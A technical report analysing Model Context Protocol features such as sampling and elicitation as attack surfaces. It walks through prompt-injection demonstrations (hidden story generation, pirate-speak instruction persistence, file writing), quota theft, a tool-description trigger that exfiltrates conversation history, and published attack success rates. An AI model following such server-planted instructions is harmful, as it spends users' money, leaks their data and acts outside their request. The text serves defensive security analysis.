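# Server-initiated features of the Model Context Protocol as attack surfaces

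## What can a tool server ask of the client?

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications, such as chat assistants and coding tools, to outside programs that give them data and functions. Its first specification is dated 5 November 2024. By July 2026 developers were downloading its main software libraries close to half a billion times a month, according to the project's release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The protocol is best known for tool calls, in which a language model uses a function on somebody else's server. Some features work in the other direction and let a server prompt the application's model, show the user a question or a link, or supply text for the model to read. Each of these gives whoever controls the server some access to the user's side of the connection, which an attacker could exploit.

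### An ordinary tool call

Suppose a user asks an assistant about the weather in San Francisco. The assistant is the *host*, the application that the user works in and that runs the language model. The host creates one *client*, a component that manages a single connection, for each outside program it connects to. Each of those programs is a *server*, and the one in this example provides weather data. A server may run on the user's own machine, where it typically serves one client, or on a company's machines, where it typically serves many.

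The architecture overview by Model Context Protocol (2026) describes a call to a weather tool. The client first requests a list of the server's tools. The server returns each tool's name, a description of what it does and a schema that formally specifies the inputs it accepts. The host merges the tools from all its servers into one list and gives that list to the model. When the user asks about the weather, the model selects the weather tool and fills in a location and units. The host intercepts the call and routes it to the right client, which forwards it to the server. The server looks up the weather and returns a short text. The host adds this text to the conversation, and the model uses it to write its answer.

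All these messages use JSON-RPC, a standard format for calling functions in another program. Model Context Protocol's *Base Protocol* (2024) defines a *request* as a message that starts an operation and carries an ID. The response repeats that ID and holds either a *result* or an error. A *notification* has no ID, and the receiver must not answer it. A server might send one to tell the client that the server's list of tools has changed.

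The server receives only a place name and a unit from the weather call, and the rest of the conversation stays with the host. This follows a design principle in the Model Context Protocol architecture specification that servers should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. The specification also makes the host responsible for enforcing security policy and consent.

### The reverse direction

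A tool server can ask the client to run a prompt through the user's language model. This feature, called *sampling*, helps when a tool needs a language model and the server may not have one. Model Context Protocol's *client concepts* (2025) gives the example of a travel server with a tool that finds the best flight. The user asks for a flight to Barcelona, the model calls the tool, and the server gathers the available flights. The server needs a language model to weigh price against convenience, so it sends the client a prompt containing the flights. The client runs the prompt through the user's model and returns the model's choice, which the server uses to complete the tool call.

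With *elicitation*, the server asks the user for input. Supabase, a database company, wants this feature so that a tool can ask the user to confirm the cost of a new project before creating it, or to approve a query that would delete data before running it. The user either fills in fields inside the client (form mode) or opens a link in a browser (URL mode). A server can also ask for the client's *roots*, the list of folders or files that the client tells it to work on.

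Sampling, elicitation and roots all depend on a *server-initiated request*, which the server sends to the client. Up to revision 2025-11-25, the server sent it as a separate message. Since revision 2026-07-28, a server that needs input to complete a client's request includes its own request in the result it returns, and the client repeats the original request with the input attached.

Other features let the server provide content to the client without requesting anything from it. *Prompts* are message templates that a user can pick, and *resources* are data such as file contents or database records. *Server instructions* are a note to the model on how to use the server.

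| Feature | Who starts it | Who sees it first | What the server gets back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Server, while handling a client's request | User, if the client shows the prompt for review; otherwise the model | The model's completion |
| Elicitation | Server, while handling a client's request | User | Form mode: the user's entries. URL mode: consent or refusal |
| Roots | Server, while handling a client's request | Client code | A list of folders or files |
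| Prompts | User, by picking one | User sees the name; the model then reads the text | The user's choice and any details filled in |
| Resources | User, model or client code, by opening one | Client code, then the model or the user | The address of the resource |
| Server instructions | Server, when a client asks what it supports | Model, if the client passes them on | Nothing |
| Notifications | Server | Client code | No reply, though the client often follows with a new request |

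The condition "while handling a client's request" became binding only recently; earlier revisions recommended it, according to the Model Context Protocol post on the 2026-07-28 release candidate. The third column describes clients that follow the documentation. In the flight example, the user should be able to read and change the server's prompt before the model sees it, and to read and change the model's answer before the server sees it. A client that skips those steps passes the server's text to the model without the user's review.

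### Whose words, and whose work

In the weather call, the user's side decided what to ask and the server answered. Sampling swaps the roles. The server's operator writes the prompt, the user's model answers it, and the user or the user's employer pays for the tokens, the units of text by which model providers bill. Techzine's *Model Context Protocol receives major update on its first anniversary* reported that servers could now run their own agentic loops, repeated rounds of model calls and tool use, with the client's tokens. In elicitation, the operator writes a question that takes up the user's attention. Unlike a message from a stranger, the question appears inside an application the user trusts.

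Like a sampling prompt, a tool result is text that the server chose and the model reads, and a hostile one can mislead the model. But a tool result arrives as data, so a client has some reason to be suspicious if it contains instructions. Sampling prompts legitimately consist of instructions, so looking for instructions in them will not separate a good server from a bad one. Server instructions pose much the same problem. The documentation of Model Context Protocol's official C# library suggests that clients might include them in a system prompt, the text that sets a model's behaviour for a whole conversation.

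The Model Context Protocol project defends sampling in its guide to client features by saying that it leaves the client "in complete control of user permissions and security measures". The design does permit this control, but whether a given client uses it depends on its developers.

### Capability declarations

Client support for these features is optional, so each side makes a *capability declaration*, which lists the optional features it supports. Clients declare sampling, elicitation and roots. Servers declare tools, prompts and resources, and whether they can announce changes to their lists of these.

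Through version 2025-11-25, the client and server exchanged capability declarations once, in an opening handshake. Since version 2026-07-28, the client includes its declaration in every request. The server sends its own in reply to a discovery request, which every server must support but clients don't have to send. Under the elicitation rules of Model Context Protocol (2026), a client can declare form mode, URL mode or both, and an empty declaration means form mode only. The server must not use a mode the client hasn't declared.

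A malicious server can ignore that rule. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation for the official Python library, the request still reaches the client, but the library returns an error because the client never offered the feature, and the whole tool call fails. Because the refusal happens on the client's side, leaving a feature switched off protects the client even if the server breaks the rule. Each client connects to exactly one server, so a host can declare sampling to a server it trusts and withhold it from the others.

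A declaration records what the software can do, not what the user has agreed to. Declarations also cover only some of the entries in the table. Server instructions arrive with the reply to the discovery request, whether or not the client declared anything, and the client's defence is to withhold them from the model. Declarations also do not establish the server's identity. Model Context Protocol's *Discovery* (2026) warns that the server reports its own name and version and that the protocol does not verify them, so clients should not base security decisions on them.

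That "should" is the specification's SHOULD, which marks a recommendation that an implementer may set aside with good reason. The specification uses MUST for requirements.

### Five revisions

The rules for these features depend on the revision that client and server use. The specification names its revisions by date.

- **2024-11-05**, the first, already had sampling, roots, prompts, resources and notifications.
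- **2025-03-26** kept those features and, according to the changelog by Model Context Protocol (2025), let servers put a descriptive message into progress notifications.
- **2025-06-18** introduced elicitation and allowed tool results to contain links to resources, as listed in Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2025).
- **2025-11-25** added URL mode, let servers include tools in a sampling request and extended default values to more kinds of form field, according to that revision's own changelog, Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2025).
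- **2026-07-28**, the revision in force, moved server-initiated requests into results, made change notifications something a client must ask for, and deprecated sampling, roots and logging, the feature by which servers send log messages to clients (Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* has the full list).

Elicitation was not deprecated. The official MCP Apps extension also lets a server supply an interactive web interface for the host to display in an isolated frame.

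Deprecated features still work. New software should not adopt them, but a client that supported sampling in early 2026 can continue to support it. Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features* (2026) gives the earliest point of removal as the first revision released on or after 28 July 2027. In a November 2026 blog post, the maintainers announced a six-month release cycle, with the next revision due on 30 March 2027 and the following one planned for 28 September (Model Context Protocol, 2026). On that schedule, sampling will remain in the specification until at least September 2027, and possibly longer, because removal requires a separate decision. Older clients and servers will also remain in use after any removal.

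The recommended replacement for sampling is for the server to call a model provider directly. The protocol will not offer another way to use the client's model. A server that calls the provider itself both writes the prompt and pays for the answer, two roles that sampling oddly split between server and client.

### Prompt injection and four attackers

Many attacks on these features rely on *prompt injection*, in which a model follows instructions in text it was given as data. A language model receives the user's question, the tool results and any server instructions as one run of text, and it has no fully reliable way to tell which parts it should obey. If the weather server's reply included a sentence telling the assistant to look something up in the user's files, the model might do it. A related attack hides instructions in tool descriptions, which the model reads when it chooses a tool.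 This attack needs none of the features in the table. Some attacks on elicitation don't need prompt injection because they target a person.

Four attackers matter for these features, and they differ in how much they control.

The most powerful attacker is an operator who built the server from the start to attack the people who install it. The operator controls the wording and timing of every message the server sends. The server can still do its advertised job well, so a user who tests it briefly would see nothing wrong.

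An attacker who compromises a server after installation gains the same powers, plus the trust its original operator earned. A one-time check before installation does little against this attacker, because the server may have been harmless then. If it runs remotely, its behaviour can later change without any change on the user's machine. The protocol is also designed to let servers change. When a server sends notice that its tool list has changed, a typical host fetches the new list at once and updates the tools the model can use, even mid-conversation.

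A server with no malicious code can also pass on hostile content. For example, a server may relay error reports or customer messages, some of them written by strangers. An attacker who writes one of these messages controls only its text, not when the server requests a completion or what form it shows. But if the server copies the message into a resource or a sampling prompt, the text still reaches the user's model. Checking the server's code for malicious behavior will not detect this attack.

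The last kind of attacker is an outsider who abuses an honest server's session or link. The outsider might obtain the identifier of another user's session with the server. Or they might start an operation, receive a link meant for one person, and persuade somebody else to open it. The harm comes from the server mistaking one person for another, even though its messages are genuine and its content is clean. Revision 2026-07-28 removed the protocol's own sessions, but servers may still track users by other means, and links remain part of elicitation.

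## How does a server use the client's model?

Model Context Protocol's *Sampling*, the guide to sampling in the official Ruby library for MCP, describes a text-summarising tool on a server that has no language model. The tool puts the words "Please summarize" in front of the text it receives and asks the client for a *completion*, the text a model produces in answer to a prompt. It then returns the completion as its own result.

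### From tool call to summary

Suppose a user gives an assistant the minutes of a long meeting, and the assistant's model calls this tool. Under revision 2026-07-28, the call would go as follows:

1. The client sends the tool call to the server. The call contains the minutes and declares that the client supports sampling.
2. The server returns a result marked "input required", with a sampling request inside it.
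3. The client shows the server's prompt to the user, who can approve, edit or refuse it.
4. The client picks a model and runs the prompt.
5. The client shows the completion to the user, who can approve or edit it.
6. The client sends the tool call again under a new ID, with the completion attached.
7. The server copies the completion into an ordinary tool result, and the host adds that to the conversation.

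Under revision 2025-11-25, the sampling request in step 2 is a separate message, and step 6 is simply the client's reply to it.

The summary comes from a separate model call. Unless the client adds something, the model receives only what the server sent and none of the user's conversation. The Model Context Protocol's guide to client features presents this as an advantage because the extra work doesn't fill up the main conversation.

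### What the request contains

A sampling request for the summary could look like this:

```json
{
  "method": "sampling/createMessage",
  "params": {
    "messages": [
      {
        "role": "user",
        "content": {
          "type": "text",
          "text": "Please summarize: The committee met on Tuesday..."
        }
      }
    ],
    "systemPrompt": "You write short, plain summaries.",
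    "modelPreferences": {
      "hints": [{ "name": "claude" }],
      "costPriority": 0.8,
      "speedPriority": 0.5,
      "intelligencePriority": 0.3
    },
    "includeContext": "none",
    "maxTokens": 500
  }
}
```

The `messages` list is the conversation that the model should continue. Each message has the role "user", for what somebody asks the model, or "assistant", for the model's earlier replies. The content can be text, an image or audio. The server writes the whole list, so a message in the user role comes from the server's operator, or from whoever wrote the minutes. The message format has no third role to mark content that didn't come from the user.

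Servers can also write assistant messages. Under Model Context Protocol's *Sampling* (2026), the text now in force, messages SHOULD NOT carry over from one sampling request to the next, so a server continuing an earlier exchange has to resend the history, including the assistant messages. The sampling rules don't specifically require the client to check that these messages match what its model produced.

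The `systemPrompt` field proposes general instructions for the model. The client may change or drop them without telling the server.

A server can't insist on a particular model, since the client may not have access to it. Instead, the server uses `modelPreferences` to rate the importance of low cost, speed and intelligence, each from 0 to 1. The request above favours a cheap model. The server can also add hints, which are full or partial model names, but the client makes the final choice. For example, if the hint names one of Anthropic's Claude models, a client without access to them could use a similar Google model.

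Every request must include `maxTokens`, the maximum length of the completion. The server sets this limit, and the client must respect it. It does little to limit the user's bill, because the prompt can be long and the server can send more requests.

The client's reply contains the completion, the reason the model stopped and the model's name, so even a harmless request for a summary normally reveals which model the user's application runs.

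### Two chances to review

When the user reviews the prompt in step 3, they can stop it if it would waste money or contains an odd request. The review in step 5 is their last chance to keep information from reaching the server, which matters most when the client has added material that the server didn't already have.

Neither review is a firm requirement. The table compares the current revision's sampling rules with those of the previous revision, set out in Model Context Protocol's *Sampling* (2025).

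| Rule | 2025-11-25 | 2026-07-28 |
|---|---|---|
| A person can deny sampling requests | SHOULD | SHOULD |
| The user can view and edit the prompt before it runs | SHOULD | SHOULD |
| The user can review the completion before the server gets it | SHOULD | SHOULD |
| The client limits the rate of requests | SHOULD | SHOULD |
| Both sides validate message content | SHOULD | SHOULD |
| Both sides limit the number of rounds in a tool loop | SHOULD | SHOULD |
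| Both sides handle sensitive data "appropriately" | MUST | MUST |
| The server sends tools only to clients that declare support for them | MUST | MUST |
| The client respects `maxTokens` | Not on the sampling page | MUST |
| The client can change or ignore `systemPrompt` and `includeContext` | Not on the sampling page | MAY |
| The client reports a user's refusal to the server | SHOULD | Not needed |

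The three rules on human review have not changed since the first revision, Model Context Protocol's *Sampling* (2024). The only MUST in the table that directly concerns the user's data uses the word "appropriately" without defining it.

A client could run every sampling request without showing it to anyone and still comply with the specification, if its developers had a good reason. In its overview, Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025) says "Users must explicitly approve any LLM sampling requests", but the "must" is in lower case, and the document makes such words binding only in capitals. It also says that the protocol cannot enforce principles like this one. The guide to client features states more plainly that human review is "not a requirement".

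The last row of the table reflects the new message pattern. Under 2025-11-25, the server waited for an answer, so the client was supposed to return an error if the user refused. Now the server doesn't wait, and if the user refuses, the client can simply not repeat the tool call. The server may not be able to tell a refusal from the user closing the application.

### Context from other servers

A server can use `includeContext` to ask the client to add material that the server didn't write. The server can set it to "none" (the default) to request nothing, "thisServer" to request context from itself, or "allServers" to request context from every server connected to the host.

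If the client added this context to the prompt, the server would receive only the completion. But the server also writes the prompt, so it could instruct the model to repeat the added context. With "allServers", a weather server could obtain what a mail server had returned earlier. This would violate the design principle that servers should not see into one another, and the user's review of the completion might be the only remaining check. "thisServer" seems safer because a server already knows what it has sent, but it would still reveal new information if "context" included the user's side of the conversation.

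The 2024 sampling page says that servers can "optionally include context from MCP servers in their prompts" but doesn't explain what that context includes. It could mean data the servers had supplied, their tool definitions, the assistant's message that led to the request, or the whole conversation. Developers trying to build the feature asked whether a request from one server should include another server's tools. In *Sampling With Tools*, a proposal to extend the feature, Chafik (2025) called context inclusion "ambiguously defined" and suggested that this may have contributed to the small number of clients that supported sampling.

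The 2026-07-28 text defines the three values, but not clearly. One passage describes the context as going into the prompt, while another has the client include it "in its response", which could suggest that the context goes straight to the server. The text also allows a client to ignore the field if it determines that the field would expose sensitive information.

By then the project was already retiring both values. Following Chafik's proposal, revision 2025-11-25 labelled them "soft-deprecated". Servers SHOULD avoid them, and SHOULD NOT use them unless the client separately declares support for adding context. Chafik first drafted a stricter rule that made using the values without that declaration an error, but later removed it.

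"Soft-deprecated" had no agreed meaning, and developers couldn't tell how it differed from "deprecated". The maintainers dropped the term in their general policy for retiring features, Model Context Protocol's *2596 spec feature lifecycle and deprecation*. Both values now count as deprecated and will be removed no later than sampling itself. The example request in the current sampling text still uses "thisServer".

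### Tools inside a sampling request

Chafik's main proposal was to let the model use tools while it answers a sampling request. Before this, to have the model look something up, a server had to describe the tools in its prompt and extract the model's tool calls from ordinary text. The change, SEP-1577, became part of revision 2025-11-25.

For example, a server might use the client's model to compare the weather in Paris and London. The server sends a sampling request containing the question and the definition of a weather tool. The model returns two tool calls, one for each city, and the client passes them to the server. The server looks up the weather and sends a second sampling request with the original question, the model's two calls and the results. The model then writes the comparison. If it needed more data, it could return more tool calls, and the loop would continue.

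The server can also let the model decide whether to call tools, require at least one call, or forbid calls. A server might forbid them in the last round to force a final answer. A server that needs data in a fixed format can define a single tool whose inputs have that format and require the model to call it, so the model has to fill in those inputs. Chafik describes this as a common workaround.

In this design the server runs every tool, so the model's calls can reach only what the server could already reach. But the tools exist only for that request, and under the 2026-07-28 text they don't have to appear in the server's normal tool list. A user who checked that list before installing the server may never have seen them.

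Tool loops also make careful review tedious. In the specification's diagram of the weather example, one question requires the user to approve the first prompt, the tool calls, the second prompt and the final answer. A loop with ten rounds of tool calls would need 22 approvals, two for each of its eleven sampling requests. One remedy in the guide to client features is to let users approve trusted operations automatically, but they would then no longer see each prompt.

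Chafik also considered a more powerful version, left out of the proposal, in which the client would run the loop itself and let the model use tools from other servers. When approving a sampling request, the user would choose from a list which tools the model could call, with the requesting server's own tools switched on by default. Chafik saw a "high potential for privacy leaks" in this design. If a user approved a Gmail tool by mistake, the model could read the user's private email while answering the server's prompt and include what it found in the completion sent to the server.

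When the model uses tools run by the requesting server, that server gets back data it looked up itself, plus the model's writing, but with other servers' tools it could get the contents of the user's accounts. The protocol left out the version with other servers' tools but did not prohibit it. As Chafik pointed out, a client could build it without any change to the protocol.

### What honest servers gain

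With sampling, a server's developer doesn't have to arrange access to a model. The server needs no *API key*, the secret code that identifies a program to a model provider for billing. This makes it easier to offer a small free tool such as the summariser, because the developer doesn't have to pay for every user's summaries or ask each user for a key. On the user's side, the client chooses the model and can pick a cheap one, limit how often a server sends requests, or refuse them.

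The client's developers do more of the work, since they have to build the review screens, the model selection and the tool loop. *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging* (Van Gent, 2026) gives this as one reason for deprecating sampling as a whole.

An open-source server described in *Secret MCP* (Jo, 2026) makes legitimate use of the client's model to turn screenshots of websites into detailed written specifications. A developer or another model can use these specifications to build similar pages. The server finds the screenshots, cuts long ones into overlapping tiles and measures their main colours. It then sends the client's model one sampling request for each website, with the images and a list of 19 sections that the specification must contain.

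Jo uses a separate request for each website because a model that sees several at once may mix them up, for instance by giving one site another's colours. For the same reason, every request sets `includeContext` to "none". In a test with two websites and nine images, the server sent two requests, and neither contained the other site's identifier. A stand-in program replaced the client's model, so the test shows that the server builds its requests correctly, but not that a real client would keep the two sites apart.

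Jo acknowledges that the "none" setting is a request that the client can alter or ignore, and that a model process left running between requests might retain something from the previous one. Where separation is important, Jo recommends starting a fresh process for each website or calling a model provider directly.

A legitimate server may also request a large number of tokens. Secret MCP allows at least 131,072 tokens for each specification, and one tool call can cover ten websites, so the completions for a single call could reach 1.3 million tokens, all on the user's account. Jo describes the allowance as a worst-case ceiling, not typical use. Still, a client that rejected every request with a high `maxTokens` would block this program along with any abusive ones.

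If the server called a provider directly, it would fully control what the model reads. It would also need its own credentials, and its developer would have to check how long the provider keeps the screenshots.

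## What can a malicious server do through sampling?

A malicious server can request completions just as an honest one does, and its operator can add anything to the prompt. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, built such a server and connected it to a widely used coding assistant. The server made the assistant write text that the user never saw, change how it answered a later question, and save a file on the user's machine.

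### Three demonstrations on one coding assistant

Unit 42 assumed that the host, client and model worked correctly and that only the server was malicious, either because its operator had built it for the attack or because an attacker had taken over a legitimate server. Unit 42 left out ordinary software flaws, attacks on the client's infrastructure and ways of tricking someone into installing the server.

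The hostile server was a modified version of "everything", Anthropic's demonstration server for trying out all of MCP's features. Unit 42 added a tool that takes a piece of code and sends the client a sampling request with a fixed prompt for a summary. The tool does summarise code, so it looks the same as a harmless tool when the assistant's model chooses which one to call. The host was a code editor whose assistant supports sampling. Unit 42 didn't name the vendor, because other assistants with sampling could have the same weakness. The user asked the assistant to summarise a source file.

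In the first demonstration, the server added an instruction to the end of its prompt, asking for a fictional story as well as the summary. The model wrote both, but the user saw a normal summary while the story appeared in the server's log. Unit 42 put the extra output at about 1,000 words, which the user paid for.

The story stayed hidden because this assistant condenses each tool result before showing it, and the condensed version left out the story. To find it, the user would have had to open the server's raw console output. Unit 42 cautions that other clients might show the full text or warn about hidden content.

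A more careful attacker could hide the story without relying on the client, though. The server receives the completion and writes the tool result itself, so it could delete the story and return only the summary. The user could then catch the attack only by reviewing the prompt, or the completion before it reached the server. Clients don't have to offer either review, and Unit 42 doesn't describe the assistant offering them.

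In the second demonstration, the server prompted the model to include an instruction in its summary. The summary, including the instruction, went back to the server and then into the conversation as a tool result. When the user next asked for improvements to the code, the assistant listed eight suggestions in pirate speak without using any tools. The instruction still had an effect because the model processes the whole conversation again at every turn. Unit 42 says this compromises the entire session, although its published example shows only one later answer. Pirate speak is easy to notice, but an attacker could choose a subtler instruction, such as one to recommend a particular software package.

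In the third demonstration, the server prompted the model to call a file-writing tool and save its whole response. The assistant did so, creating a new file in a local folder. It mentioned the file in the middle of its summary, where a user could easily miss it.

This result is weaker than it looks because the malicious server supplied the file-writing tool itself. A server that can already write files on the user's machine can do so without the model. The attack would matter more if the tool belonged to another server, such as the common filesystem server. Unit 42 raises this possibility but doesn't demonstrate it. It also doesn't explain whether the model called the tool while answering the sampling request or later, after reading the tool result in the main conversation.

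Unit 42 does not report how many attempts it made or what share succeeded. Its demonstrations show that one client allowed these attacks, but not how often they would work on that client or others.

The server in these tests sent its sampling requests as separate messages, as servers did up to revision 2025-11-25. That method fails under revision 2026-07-28. According to the Model Context Protocol's documentation for the official Python library, a tool that requests a completion directly now gets an error, because the connection has no channel for requests from the server. An attacker would have to write some new code to return the request as the result of the tool call, but could keep the same hostile prompt.

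### What hidden use costs

A thousand English words are roughly 1,300 tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for one of the strongest current models, lists $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At those prices, Unit 42's hidden story would cost the user about five cents.

A tool loop can cost far more, because the server sends the whole history again in every round. Suppose the first request contains 2,000 input tokens and each round adds 1,000, made up of the model's tool call and the server's reply. The second round then sends 3,000 tokens, the third 4,000, and the twentieth 21,000. Over *n* rounds, the total is:

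2,000 × *n* + 1,000 × *n*(*n* − 1)/2

Over 20 rounds, the input totals 20 × 2,000 + 1,000 × 190 = 230,000 tokens, which cost $1.84. The model's output would add at most $0.80, if the model wrote all 1,000 tokens added in each round.

Caching can reduce the input cost because model providers charge less for text they have recently processed and stored. Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens to read stored text. In the 20-round loop, 209,000 of the 230,000 input tokens are repeats. The table shows the input cost with and without caching, excluding any charge for storage.

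| Rounds | Input tokens | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20,000 | $0.16 | $0.05 |
| 10 | 65,000 | $0.52 | $0.10 |
| 20 | 230,000 | $1.84 | $0.21 |
| 40 | 860,000 | $6.88 | $0.49 |

Without caching, doubling the number of rounds from 20 to 40 nearly quadruples the cost. Each client's developers decide whether it caches, since Chafik left caching rules for a later proposal. A malicious server could also defeat caching that depends on the beginning of the history staying the same. The server writes out the history for every request, so it could change a word near the start each time, and the provider would have to reprocess everything after it.

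A user might not notice a $1.84 charge, but a server that ran one uncached loop a day for each of 1,000 users would consume $1,840 worth of input a day at no charge to its operator. The operator would also receive the completions and could use them for unrelated work. Users with a fixed subscription would lose part of their allowance instead of paying more.

High spending doesn't prove abuse, however. Jo's honest website server can request up to 1.3 million output tokens in a single tool call. At Fable 5.2's price, that worst case would cost about $52, far more than the hostile loop. A client that checked only the total would flag the wrong server. It would also need to check whether the amount of work makes sense for the tool the user called.

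### How often sampling attacks succeed

*Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) measured the *attack success rate*, the share of attack attempts that reach their goal, by running 847 attack scenarios on three models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. Of these scenarios, 710 were adapted from two existing collections of attacks on AI agents, InjecAgent and AgentDojo. The other 137 were new and tested attacks specific to the protocol, including sampling attacks and attacks that spread from one server to another.

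Maloyan and Namiot used servers for files, code repositories, databases and Slack, along with a custom server for unusual uses of the protocol. For comparison, they connected equivalent tools to the models through direct function calls, without MCP. They kept the attack text, prompting method and network delay the same in both set-ups.

| Where the attack enters | Without MCP | With MCP | Difference |
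|---|---|---|---|
| A resource | 31.2% | 47.8% | 16.6 points |
| A tool result | 28.4% | 52.1% | 23.7 points |
| One server, aimed at another | 19.7% | 61.3% | 41.6 points |
| A sampling prompt | Not measured | 67.2% | None |

Sampling attacks had the highest success rate of the four. Maloyan and Namiot also reported how often these attacks leaked sensitive information and how often their effects persisted into later sessions.

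| Outcome | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeded | 58.3% | 71.4% | 72.1% |
| Information leaked | 42.1% | 53.8% | 61.2% |
| Effect persisted | 31.7% | 38.2% | 44.6% |

Maloyan and Namiot report sampling figures without defining success for a sampling attack or saying how many of the 137 new scenarios used sampling. Even if all 137 did, and each model ran each scenario once, the margin of error for each model would be about eight percentage points either way, which is much larger than the gap between GPT-4o and Llama.

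The leak rates are even harder to interpret. They could be shares of all attempts or only of the successful ones. In the second case, Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked information in about 25% of all attempts, not 42%. It is also unclear what information the model could have leaked, since an ordinary sampling call contains only what the server sent. Maloyan and Namiot write that the host handles a server's message the same way as the user's input, which might mean that their client ran sampling prompts inside the user's conversation. If so, the leak rates may not apply to a client that keeps sampling prompts separate from the conversation. The persistence rates are also hard to interpret, because an effect can reach a later session only if some part of the system stores it, and Maloyan and Namiot don't identify that part.

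The paper's broader claim is that MCP makes attacks more successful. The sampling result can't support this, because there is no non-MCP figure to compare with 67.2%. For the other attacks, the abstract gives an increase of "23-41%", but the differences in the results table range from 16.6 to 41.6 percentage points. The abstract leaves out the smallest difference, for attacks through resources, and confuses percentage points with percent. The relative increases in success rate were 53% for resources, 83% for tool results and 211% for attacks across servers.

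The overall success rate with MCP, 52.8%, is also hard to reconstruct. The overall rate without MCP, 26.4%, is the simple average of the three rates above it, but the three corresponding MCP rates average 53.7%, or 57.1% with sampling included. Weighting each attack by its number of scenarios might explain the 52.8%, but Maloyan and Namiot don't give those numbers.

Their analysis of the protocol also gets sampling wrong. In their example, a server declares the sampling capability, and they warn that a server that declared only resources could later start sending sampling requests. Under the November 2024 Model Context Protocol rules, the client declares sampling, not the server, so a server that never mentioned sampling hasn't gained a new permission by using it.

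A later version of the work, the doctoral thesis *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026), avoids some of these problems. It reports results from 847 scenarios on the same three models, and correctly gives the range as 16.6 to 41.6 percentage points and the average as 53.7%. The thesis cautions that the rates apply to the particular agents, tools and configurations tested. It still lists sampling among the protocol's weaknesses, but its table of results has no row for sampling attacks.

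All three models date from 2024, and there appears to be no newer published success rate for sampling attacks. Recent benchmarks test other kinds of attack. *MCP-SafetyBench* (2025) includes hostile tool descriptions and tool results but not sampling. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) covers three families of attack and also omits sampling. *COPEX* (Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in October 2026 against 25 types of attack, none of which uses sampling.

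Birhan and colleagues' results show why the 2024 figures may not carry over to newer models. Attacks through tool results succeeded in 61.5% of trials on average, but the rate was 20% with Claude Opus 4.7, 46.7% with GPT-5.5 and 100% with Gemini 3.1. Each model's rate comes from 15 trials, so small differences may be due to chance, but the gap between 20% and 100% is too large for that. An average over three older models is therefore weak evidence about the model a particular user has today.

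### What sampling adds to a hostile tool result

Anyone who controls a server can also put hostile text in its tool results. Unit 42's pirate instruction went through sampling and then entered the main conversation in a tool result. The server could have written the instruction directly into that result. Unit 42 didn't test this simpler attack, so its demonstration doesn't establish that sampling made a difference.

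Sampling adds most to an attacker's options when the goal is to use the user's quota. A long tool result can also waste input tokens, much like the malicious resource described in *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025), which overwhelms the client with very large responses, but this waste gives the attacker nothing useful. To get work out of the model through a tool result, the attacker would have to persuade it to do an unrelated task and send the answer back, for example as the input to another tool call. The model might refuse, or the user might notice the extra call.

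With sampling, an attacker can put a request directly in the prompt. The model is supposed to follow that prompt, and the client is supposed to return the completion to the server. Even a model that ignored every instruction in a tool result could still write Unit 42's story, because the request came in the prompt it was meant to answer. Better resistance to prompt injection therefore won't stop this kind of theft. The client or the user has to notice that a code summariser is requesting a story it doesn't need.

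An attacker who wants the user's conversation can usually get it more easily through a tool result or tool description than through sampling. The main model reads them alongside the conversation, which an ordinary sampling call leaves out. *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, demonstrates an attack that uses only a tool description. The description contains an instruction to send the whole conversation to the server once the user types a certain phrase. Until then, the tool can behave normally. The attacker can choose a trigger that suggests valuable material, such as the typical form of an API key or the name of an internal project.

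A malicious server can use sampling to steal information if the client adds other material to the prompt or lets the model use other servers' tools, as in Chafik's Gmail example. A client can prevent this by keeping those tools out of sampling and following the current Model Context Protocol specification's default of adding no context, but Trail of Bits' attack would still work.

In the normal flow, the main model has no obvious reason to trust a completion more than other text from the server, because the completion reaches it as an ordinary tool result, which the server could have changed or written itself. An attacker might also hope for that extra trust, since the user's own model wrote the completion.

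This would change if a client kept the sampling exchange in the main conversation. The server's prompt might then look like a user message and the completion like an earlier assistant answer, which could give hostile text more authority than it would have in a tool result. Maloyan and Namiot's description of sampling attacks fits such a client better than one that runs sampling separately.

The provider also records a completion under the user's account. If a server used sampling to produce material that the provider forbids, the provider could hold the user responsible. The server's operator can't create the same record by writing that material into a tool result.

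The comparison may change when the server is honest and the attacker controls only a document that the server processes. In the earlier summarising example, the meeting minutes go into a user message, straight after the server's instruction to summarise. A hostile sentence there might look more like part of the request than it would in a tool result. But the model might also leave the sentence out of its summary, which would keep it out of the main conversation. Neither Unit 42 nor Maloyan and Namiot measured these effects.

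Maloyan and Namiot found that attacks succeeded 67.2% of the time through sampling and 52.1% through tool results. They kept the attack text the same between set-ups with and without MCP, but not between these two routes, so the gap could come from the wording or goals of the attacks. A fair test would put the same text into a sampling prompt and a tool result, with the same model and client, and count how often each achieved the same outcome. It would also need to report results separately for clients that add context to sampling prompts and those that don't.

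Until somebody runs that test, the main reasons to treat sampling as a separate danger are quota theft and clients that share extra context or tools. Switching sampling off removes both risks, but a server can still plant instructions in tool results, and that danger grows with the number of connected servers. In Maloyan and Namiot's tests, attacks succeeded 47.8% of the time when the hostile server was the only one connected, and 78.3% when it was one of five.

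## Can a server trick users with forms and links?

Elicitation lets a server question the user directly, whereas sampling attacks and hostile tool results target the language model. The user may know passwords that the model has never seen. The protocol bans some of these questions, but a malicious server can ignore the ban. The user must then rely on what the client displays and on noticing that something is wrong.

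### Form mode

Suppose a user asks an assistant to create a database, and the server needs a few more details. It could send this request:

```json
{
  "method": "elicitation/create",
  "params": {
    "mode": "form",
    "message": "Choose a name and place for the database.",
    "requestedSchema": {
      "type": "object",
      "properties": {
        "name": { "type": "string", "title": "Database name" },
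        "region": {
          "type": "string",
          "title": "Region",
          "enum": ["Frankfurt", "Oregon"],
          "default": "Frankfurt"
        },
        "backups": {
          "type": "boolean",
          "title": "Daily backups",
          "default": true
        }
      },
      "required": ["name"]
    }
  }
}
```

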